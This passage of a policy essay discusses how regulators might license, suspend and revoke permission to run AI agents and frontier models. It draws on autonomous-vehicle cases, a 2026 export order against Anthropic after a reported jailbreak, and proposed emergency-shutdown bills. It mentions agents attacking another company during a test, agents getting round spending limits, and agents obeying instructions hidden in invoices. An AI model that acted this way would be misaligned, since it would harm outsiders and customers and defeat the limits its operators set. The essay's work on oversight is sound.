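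These penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company financed by General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no time limit, and Cruise never regained permission to run vehicles without a driver, although it updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service. Cruise had itself paused all driving nationwide, so the suspension may not have been the only cause. But an indefinite suspension can end a business without a formal revocation.

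### Tesla: misleading the public

From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although the cars needed a driver's constant supervision. The California DMV made accusations against Tesla in November 2023, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, a judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days.

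In December the DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It put the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer licence on hold permanently and gave the company 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before its dealer licence would be suspended. Tesla avoided both suspensions by dropping the term from its Californian marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026). The company has also sued to overturn the finding, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

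The DMV stopped Cruise 22 days after the crash, but its case against Tesla took more than two years from accusation to outcome. Part of the difference is justified. Cruise had not given the regulator a fact it needed to judge an immediate danger, while Tesla's advertisements were public and anyone could check them against the cars. Tesla could also fix the problem by changing its wording.

Still, Tesla's advertisements were themselves a risk, because a driver who believes that a car drives itself may stop watching the road. Giving Tesla the chance to correct them also did little to deter other companies, which could conclude that they can use a misleading name without penalty if they drop it within 60 days of a final decision. A fine for the years in which Tesla used the term would have been a better deterrent than a suspension, and would not have closed any showrooms.

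### Seven grounds and what to prove

A regulator needs a standard of proof, meaning how sure it must be of the facts. Most civil and administrative cases require only that a fact be more likely true than not. The US Supreme Court accepted this standard in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), a fraud case in which the financial regulator had permanently banned someone from the investment-advice business. A stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", requires the fact to be highly probable.

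A regulator also needs a threshold for how serious the danger must be, separate from how strong the evidence must be, because an official could be quite sure that a risk is small or have only slight evidence of an enormous one. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, the robotaxi rules approved in April 2026, sets two thresholds of danger. The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit with 30 days' notice if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", and immediately if they pose an "imminent hazard".

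For AI agents, the ordinary standard of proof would be enough for most facts. Clear and convincing evidence seems fairer for an allegation of deliberate deception, because a holder found to have deceived deliberately would lose its second chance and much of its reputation.

| Ground | Fault or risk | What the regulator should have to prove before revoking | What should normally come first |
|---|---|---|---|
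| False statement to the regulator | Fault | The statement or omission could have changed a decision, and the holder knew it was misleading | A correction and a fine |
| Refusal or obstruction of an audit | Fault | The request was lawful and specific, and the holder still refused after a judge had reviewed it | A daily fine, then a halt to whatever the auditor cannot inspect |
| Repeated breach of conditions | Fault | The holder broke a condition again after a written warning and a fair chance to comply | A fine and stricter conditions |
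| Inability to stop or account for agents | Risk | The holder failed a stop test or could not trace consequential actions, and failed again after time to repair | Fewer agents, fewer tools and lower spending limits |
| Serious harm | Either | The agent caused the harm, and the harm reveals grave fault or a danger that conditions cannot control | A halt to the function that caused it |
| Failure to correct a known defect | Both | The holder knew of the defect, could have removed the danger and missed a reasonable deadline | An order to repair it, with the function off until then |
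| New facts that would have barred the licence | Risk | The regulator would have had to refuse the application if it had known them | New conditions and time to meet them |

**False statements** deserve harsh treatment because a regulator sees so little for itself. An operator might declare that its agent cannot pay anyone without approval when it can. The regulator should be able to suspend the licence by showing only that the declaration was wrong and important, as with Cruise. To revoke it, the regulator should have to prove that the operator knew the declaration was wrong, since large companies file thousands of documents and some will contain honest mistakes. California lets the DMV act immediately against a manufacturer that deploys autonomous functions it left out of its application. The same rule would suit agents because a change of settings can give them a new function.

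**Refusal to cooperate** is harder to penalise appropriately. In California, a manufacturer can lose its permit immediately for a misrepresentation about safety, but only after 30 days' notice for failing to answer an information request. A company with a serious problem to hide may therefore do better to say nothing. The regulator shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of wrongdoing, because the company may have a sound objection about trade secrets or customers' privacy. Once a judge has rejected the objection, though, the regulator should be able to stop whatever it cannot inspect. For example, if an operator won't show how its agent handles payments, the regulator could stop the agent from handling them but let it continue answering email.

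**Repeated breaches** should be judged by their rate rather than their number. An operator whose agents make a million payments a year and break the rules in 10 of them is doing much better than one with three breaches in 100 payments. California has begun to collect counts of breaches by driverless cars. Since July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). But the California State Assembly points out that the notices carry no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with them. Manufacturers therefore cannot tell how many notices would endanger their permits.

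**Inability to stop or account for agents** can be tested in advance. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took no action against Waymo's permit, but driverless-car manufacturers must now answer such calls within 30 seconds and direct their fleets out of an emergency area within two minutes of a message. A regulator could set similar targets for AI agents and hold unannounced drills, in which an operator has five minutes to stop every agent and an hour to list what each one did that day.

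The robotaxi rules also require a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keeps it for three years in a form nobody can edit. But Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian after the collision, so a recorder that met only this minimum would have missed the fact in dispute. A recording rule for agents should cover what an agent does after something goes wrong, including any attempt to repair or hide it.

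Serious harm should prompt an investigation but should not be enough by itself to revoke a licence, because the size of the harm depends partly on luck. Suppose two operators give their agents the same careless permissions. One agent empties a customer's account, while the other is stopped by the bank's daily limit after taking £200. If revocation depended on harm alone, the first operator would lose its licence and the second would keep running its agent with the same dangerous permissions. The Atomic Energy Act avoids this by basing the decision on what an accident reveals about the plant.

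To revoke a licence for **failure to correct a known defect**, the regulator has to establish when the holder learned of the defect and what the holder could have done about it. The catering company cannot retrain its developer's model, but it can take away the agent's bank access within minutes, so it has no excuse for letting the agent keep making payments while it waits for an update. When NHTSA has an open recall on a driving system, the DMV can suspend the affected vehicles immediately and leave the rest of the fleet on the road.

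**New facts** are the ground most open to abuse. A new government that dislikes a type of agent could claim that it would have refused the licence. The ground should cover only discoveries about the agent or its model, such as a hidden ability to get round spending limits. If only its policy has changed, the government should change the rules for every licence holder.

### Milder steps and the threat of revocation

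*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, is the standard argument for milder sanctions before revocation. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, is at the base. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and, at the top, revocation. The regulator moves up if the company resists and back down if it cooperates. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls the pyramid arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement of recent years.

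Lesser sanctions make the threat of revocation more credible. If a regulator can only revoke a licence or do nothing, a company knows the regulator will usually ignore small breaches. Suppose a licence is worth £1 million and the company sees a 1% chance of losing it over an unapproved payment, which gives the threat an expected cost of £10,000. A £30,000 fine that the company thinks is 90% likely has an expected cost of £27,000, so it deters the company more. The regulator can also defend a revocation much more easily in court if the company has ignored several fines. Braithwaite argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can speak more softly when they carry big sticks and have a hierarchy of lesser sanctions.

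In August 2023 the California DMV could not order Cruise to run fewer cars, and two months later it stopped the whole service. New rules allow the DMV to reduce a fleet's size, hours or service area, or to require a person in each vehicle. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also lists limits on speed and weather. The manufacturer can have a restriction lifted by submitting data showing how it dealt with the problem. An agent regulator could similarly limit how many agents an operator runs, how much they spend and which tools they use, or require a person to approve each action.

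The enforcement pyramid, which escalates from warnings to revocation, works poorly when harm comes quickly. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, a warning letter is useless, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Agents can also do a great deal of damage between one letter and the next. Six steps of three months each would take 18 months, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

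This is a good reason to let a regulator start with a more severe sanction, but not to abolish the milder ones. The regulator should choose its first sanction according to the danger, then adjust it according to the company's conduct. California's rules already work roughly this way. The DMV can restrict a permit immediately when it finds an imminent hazard, without trying anything milder first, and must lift the restriction once the manufacturer has dealt with the problem. A regulator that starts with an emergency order will sometimes be wrong, so the procedure for challenging such orders is very important.

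The pyramid also works only if the regulator deals with the same operators repeatedly. A developer with billions invested in data centres will face the same regulator next year, but an operator with three employees can close its company after the second warning and open another. If the same people control both companies, the regulator should count the old company's record when the new one applies for a licence.

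### An act nobody could foresee

In October 2021 a test vehicle of the Chinese company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, less than three seconds after its driving system shut down. Investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which could trigger a false signal that the vehicle was in the wrong place. California's DMV soon withdrew the company's permit. Pony.ai corrected the code, NHTSA accepted the repair for all three affected vehicles, and the DMV restored the permit by late 2022, at first only for driving with a safety driver on board.

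A reasonable engineer might not have predicted that chain of errors, so revoking the licence as punishment would have been unjust. The DMV acted sensibly in stopping the vehicles until someone understood the crash, because it could not know at first how common the fault was. But more than a year is a long time to wait after a quick repair, and a regulator should have to explain why a restriction continues once the licence holder has shown that the cause is gone.

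Everyone who runs an AI agent knows that it may do something unexpected, though operators will often say, usually correctly, that they could not have foreseen the particular act. An operator can prepare by setting limits that hold whatever the agent decides, such as a cap on payments at the bank. An unexpected act is weak evidence of fault if the operator had such limits, but an operator without them took a foreseeable risk. If the agent repeats the act, the operator can no longer call it unforeseeable.

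### A flaw that every competitor shares

Suppose researchers find that every purchasing agent on the market follows instructions hidden in invoices. If the regulator revokes one operator's licence, that operator's customers will move to competitors whose agents have the same flaw. If it revokes every operator's licence, thousands of businesses will have to pay their bills by hand the next morning, and some suppliers will wait weeks for their money.

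When a flaw affects every operator's agents, changing the terms of all licences is better than a general shutdown, unless the flaw is so dangerous that no new condition could contain it. Section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act allows new regulations to change licence terms in this way. An agent regulator with a similar power could order every operator to obtain a person's approval before an agent pays a new bank account, set a deadline for fixing the flaw, and act against operators that miss it.

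When the ground for revocation is fault, it is a poor excuse that other operators do the same. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity. If every operator overstated how closely people supervise its agents, the regulator might reasonably start with the largest, but it should publish its reasons and pursue the others too. Otherwise the largest operator could fairly complain of favouritism.

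### Harm during a developer's internal test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a licence covered only the supply of models to customers, the attack might not breach its conditions, even though it harmed an outsider. The licence would also need a condition on testing.

California gives separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service, so the DMV could withdraw Cruise's driverless permits without forbidding tests with a person at the wheel. A developer's licence could similarly include a separate permission for tests in which agents can reach the internet. After an attack like July's, the regulator could suspend that permission until the developer proved that it could contain its agents. The suspension would not affect customers of the developer's finished products. The developer could also keep testing in a closed environment,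 which is important because it would be less safe if it stopped testing for dangerous abilities.

Revocation would require more evidence. In OpenAI's case, a regulator would have to find out who saw the 27 June security warning described in Casar's letter, what it showed, and whether those people had the authority to stop the test. If nobody read the warning, that would suggest poor supervision, for which new conditions may be enough. If managers understood that agents were attacking another company and kept the test running to get its results, the regulator would have a strong case for revoking the testing permission.

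### An operator that reports its own failure

An operator that reports a failure gives the regulator information it might never have found otherwise. If the operator loses its licence as a result, it and its competitors will probably stay silent next time. Let p be the chance that the regulator would discover an unreported failure, H the penalty if it does, and R the penalty after a report. An operator that cares only about money will report if R < pH. If p is 10% and H is £500,000, R has to be less than £50,000. An operator that would lose a licence worth £500,000 whether it reported the failure or was caught hiding it will therefore keep quiet.

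The regulator can improve these odds by lowering R, by raising H, or by raising p through audits and independent records. R should not fall to zero, because an operator could then neglect its agents and confess after every accident. An operator that confesses should still have to repair the fault and compensate anyone who lost money, but the regulator can waive the fine.

American prosecutors use a similar approach. In 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the medical company Balt for foreign bribery because it had voluntarily disclosed the misconduct, cooperated fully and remedied it. Balt still had to give up about $1.2 million. Cruise offered to cooperate only after the government told it about the investigation, and it received a criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement. The difference in outcome gives companies a reason to report early, though neither case shows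 how many others have done so because of it.

The regulator should be lenient only in how it penalises fault. If an operator honestly reports the same loss of control three times, the regulator should not penalise it for the reports, but should restrict its agents because the operator still cannot control them. The regulator should announce this policy in advance so that nobody mistakes a restriction for a punishment. METR's worry about discouraging disclosure is a good reason to reduce fines, but not to leave a dangerous agent running.

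### A graded decision on the purchasing agent

Suppose the catering company also ran its agent for 20 other caterers in November, under a licence to move their money, and the accountant's findings concern this service. The wine payments of 11 November lacked the approval the licence required, the approval record for the dairy is lost, and nobody can tell who paid the fishmonger. The wine arrived, nobody lost money, and the company had received no earlier warning.

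The regulator should send a written warning about the wine and impose a small fine, perhaps £1,000, for the lost record, so that the company does not benefit from losing evidence. Within 14 days the company should give the agent its own bank login, store a second copy of every approval, and have the bank hold any payment that takes a supplier's daily total above £5,000 until an employee releases it. Until then, an employee should approve every payment.

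If the agent gets round the limit again in January, the regulator should fine the company and require approval of every payment for another three months. If the company ignores that requirement or cannot stop the agent when asked, the regulator should suspend the agent's permission to make payments. The agent could still compare prices and prepare orders, and the 20 customers could pay the invoices themselves.

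The regulator would be justified in revoking the licence if the company regained its permission, kept the same settings and lost control again. It would also be justified in doing so, without any of these steps, if a manager had created the approval for 11 November after the event and given it to the accountant as genuine. The regulator would need clear and convincing evidence that the manager knew the approval was false and that the company's owners took part or covered it up. If the manager acted alone and the owners reported it as soon as they found out, the company should keep its licence and the manager should lose any role in approving payments.

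## Suspension, appeal and what happens when permission ends

A regulator dealing with the catering company could take weeks over each step. The US Commerce Department acted much faster in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to withhold two new models from all foreigners about a day after Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Customers everywhere lost both models that evening. No AI licence existed, but the order worked much like a suspension. It shows what happens to a developer and its customers when officials have no set procedure to follow.

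### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon's researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

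At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a confidential letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to have a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it cut off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

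Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter gave no evidence for this. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

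Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. When Anthropic later tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit.

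Anthropic had an interest in that result. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published nothing that contradicts the result. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from foreign intelligence services, because they could get the same help elsewhere.

### An export without anything leaving the country

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

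The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A BIS regulation requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the order also covered a programmer in Canada.

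The more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

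Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defence the government might raise, that access to Fable 5 gives away the technology because a foreign competitor could train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this weak because the rules do not treat it as an export when a company gives a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

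Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds an argument based on the model's answers more plausible, since instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. The company dropped the case after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

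The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department could therefore cut off all foreigners' access to Fable 5 by itself, although a licence for one foreign company could have involved all four departments.

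### How the order ended

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether Anthropic had been able to see it and fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. The letter of 12 June had covered how to apply for a licence but not what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction removed.

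Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5 back, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to organisations the government had approved. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

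Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

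This was very close to a suspended licence. An activity that had been lawful on Friday afternoon needed permission by the evening. The government first withheld that permission, then restored it with conditions. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. A developer that hears this will probably treat the process as compulsory.

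Anthropic lacked the protections that normally come with a licence. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, complains that private letters settled the dispute without leaving any published standard. The next developer therefore cannot tell what sort of jailbreak would get its model shut down.

### What a licence holder is usually entitled to

Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how American federal agencies make decisions, protects most holders of federal licences. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must tell the holder in writing which facts may justify doing so and give the holder a chance to comply. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

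Section 558(c) would not have helped Anthropic, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from it. Congress also excluded the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so anyone who sues over an export control must generally argue that officials went beyond what the statute allows or violated the Constitution. By choosing export law, the government therefore left the other side with very few procedural rights.

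The Constitution's guarantee of due process still applies. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge, who could get a full hearing later and recover the money. It weighed how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake and how much more procedure would help, and how much that would burden the government and the public.

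A rough formula can help a regulator decide whether to hold a hearing before shutting down an AI model. Let p₀ be the chance of a mistaken shutdown without a hearing, p₁ the chance with one, L the loss from a mistaken shutdown, and D the expected harm from waiting. The hearing should come first if (p₀ − p₁)L > D. Suppose a two-day hearing would cut the chance of a mistake from 40% to 10%, and a mistaken shutdown would cost $100 million. The hearing would then save an expected $30 million. If waiting two days adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion cyberattack, D is $10 million and the regulator should hold the hearing first. If the added chance is 5%, D is $50 million and the regulator should shut the model down at once.

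Courts do not do such sums, and officials would have to guess the inputs, but the formula shows that the balance changes once the model is off. Waiting for a hearing is then no longer dangerous, so D falls almost to zero, while the loss from a mistake grows every day. An emergency therefore justifies delaying a hearing until after the shutdown, but no further.

The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York had suspended John Barchi, a racehorse trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but found that it had violated due process because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side. Anthropic's models were off for 18 days, three days longer than his suspension.

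### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act and in aviation

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill that would also license private verifiers, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, and so block one dangerous function while leaving the rest running.

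A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons, and issue a final order that lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed.

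US aviation law has allowed emergency revocations for decades. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate, an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally keeps the certificate valid until the board decides. If the FAA declares an emergency, the revocation takes effect immediately. Since 2000, the holder has had 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency, and the board has had five days to decide. If it finds none, the holder can resume flying while the main appeal continues.

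| | Commerce order, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Emergency revocation in aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | Unacceptable risk of use by certain foreign military intelligence services | Imminent catastrophic risk | Safety requires the order to take effect immediately |
| Notice beforehand | Disputed verbal requests | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time | Notice of the charges, but no hearing first |
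| First review | None outside the Commerce Department | A hearing by the Secretary or an officer the Secretary picks, with a decision within 30 days of the request | The NTSB reviews the emergency within five days |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None on the revocation, but the NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days |
| Conditions for lifting | None stated | Stated in the order | The holder wins the appeal or qualifies for a new certificate |
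| Burden of proof | Anthropic had to apply for a licence | On the Secretary | On the FAA |
| Courts | Only narrow grounds for a challenge | Constitutional claims at any time, others only after a final order | A federal appeals court, after the NTSB's decision |

The FRONTIER Act is clearly better than what happened in June. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. A spoken description of somebody else's report would hardly be enough. The threshold is also much higher. Amazon's jailbreak would have had to create a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and on the public evidence it did not come close.

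Review is the weak part of the suspension process under the FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary would judge the Secretary's own order. In aviation, the NTSB is independent of the FAA. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could wait 30 days for an answer. Courts could not consider ordinary legal objections until there was a final order, and the Secretary could let the provisional order expire after 45 days without issuing one. A repeat of the 18-day shutdown could therefore end before any judge could consider whether the evidence was good enough.

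An independent reviewer would also help ease suspicions about the government's motives. In March the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found this was retaliation for the company's public criticism. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon. Neither ruling concerned the Commerce order, and nothing published proves that spite motivated it. But when the department that issues an order also judges it, even a sound order will look retaliatory.

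Congress could fix much of this by copying the five-day review from aviation. Rasser proposes a similar process, in which an independent agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy and publish a written determination within 30 days. Three days is too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but it should be enough to find out whether one reported jailbreak works and whether other models give the same answers.

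The bill also has a loophole. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason could still try to use other laws. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get the models, so a future Secretary could send much the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply.

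### What has to stop

People at several companies have to carry out a regulator's order. If a regulator suspends the catering company's permission to run its purchasing agent, the developer can block the company's access to the model, but that may not stop the agent. Many programs switch automatically to another model when the first one doesn't respond. The agent could then keep buying food using a model that nobody has tested with its instructions.

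In June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every tool that called the two models, including through another supplier's software, and to check what each tool would use instead. A company without such a list will have trouble obeying an order on the day it is issued.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and digital tokens that let an agent use other systems. Some tokens work until they expire, even if the server that issued them has since revoked them. If the bank accepts a token for an hour without checking with that server, the agent can keep making payments for up to an hour after the company withdraws its permission. The bank therefore has to block the agent's login itself. It also has to cancel any payments the agent has scheduled, which will otherwise go out even if the agent is no longer running.

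Unfinished tasks are the hardest part of shutting down an agent. The agent may have dropped one fish supplier before ordering from the next, or paid a deposit without recording it. If there is time, the company should first stop the agent from starting anything new, then have the bank hold its payments while an employee finishes or reverses each open task, and only then shut the agent down. If the agent is attacking another company's servers, somebody should revoke its credentials and cut its network connection at once, and deal with the unfinished tasks later.

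Nobody should delete the agent or its model during a suspension. METR's researchers could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a suspension order should require the developer to keep a sealed copy that investigators can test. Otherwise the shutdown may destroy evidence that the licence holder needs for an appeal.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

An order for a partial shutdown works only if the developer is technically able to carry it out. In June Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so an order that covered only some users ended up affecting all of them.

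Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

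Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a computing threshold, and that a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day. That penalty is twice the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. The events that would allow an order include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

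These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but some of the harm may already have happened by the time the government can act. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act before the harm happens, but doesn't require developers to build the controls that would make its action precise. The two bills would work well together, but Congress would have to reconcile them because section 8 bars orders issued under any other law on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to the section.

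A duty to maintain a shutdown control is the least controversial part of the bill, since a developer needs to be able to stop its own model even if no regulator ever orders it to. But an attacker or a careless employee could also trigger the control. The developer would have to protect it at least as well as the model's weights, and test it regularly on part of the system.

### Customers who lose the service

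Customers got no warning of the shutdown in June. Maldonado notes that British lawmakers pointed to hospitals, companies and researchers that were using Fable 5 when it was shut down. The shutdown also hurt some of the people best placed to prevent cyberattacks, who used the models to find and fix vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

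Customers have almost no procedural rights in such cases. The order was addressed to Anthropic, which chose to negotiate, so Legion had to bring its own lawsuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, also, only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. Giving millions of users a hearing in an emergency would be impractical, but a reviewer could take written evidence from a few important groups, such as hospitals, and consider exceptions for them. Trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, so exceptions were possible.

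When the danger is less urgent, the regulator can allow time to wind down. A catering company that loses its licence to run an agent for 20 other caterers, for example, could have 30 days. During that time it would take no new customers, and an employee would approve every payment. Each customer would get its order history, supplier list and unpaid invoices in a form that another company's software can read. Any money the company held for customers should go back to them first, which is much easier if the licence required it to keep that money in a separate account from the start.

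A competitor could also take over the service. American bank regulators often arrange this for failed banks, preferring to close them on a Friday so that another bank can open the branches on Monday. An agent is harder to hand over than a bank account because it comes with permissions. The 20 caterers allowed one company to spend their money and may not want to trust another. Each caterer should have to agree before the new operator gets access to its bank account, and the new operator should test the agent with the operator's own model and settings before letting it pay anyone.

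The drawback of a wind-down period is that it lets an operator that has lost the regulator's trust keep working for another month. If the operator falsified records, the regulator should refuse one or appoint someone else to run the service until it closes. The regulator might also require operators to file a wind-down plan before they get a licence, because a company that has just lost its licence has little money and its engineers are looking for other jobs.

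### Copies and operators abroad

A suspension works fully only on models that run on their developer's servers, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Maldonado therefore concludes that governments should evaluate open-weight models before publication. Maldonado also argues that officials should have to show that open or foreign models do not already offer the same ability before they restrict an American model. Without that test, an order may move users to a model that no American official can switch off.

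To deal with copies, the FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to models made by modifying the original weights and to later models trained largely on the original model's outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. That would prevent a company from renaming a banned model and releasing it again. The order would probably not cover a stranger who downloaded the weights a month earlier, and even if it did, the government would have to find that person.

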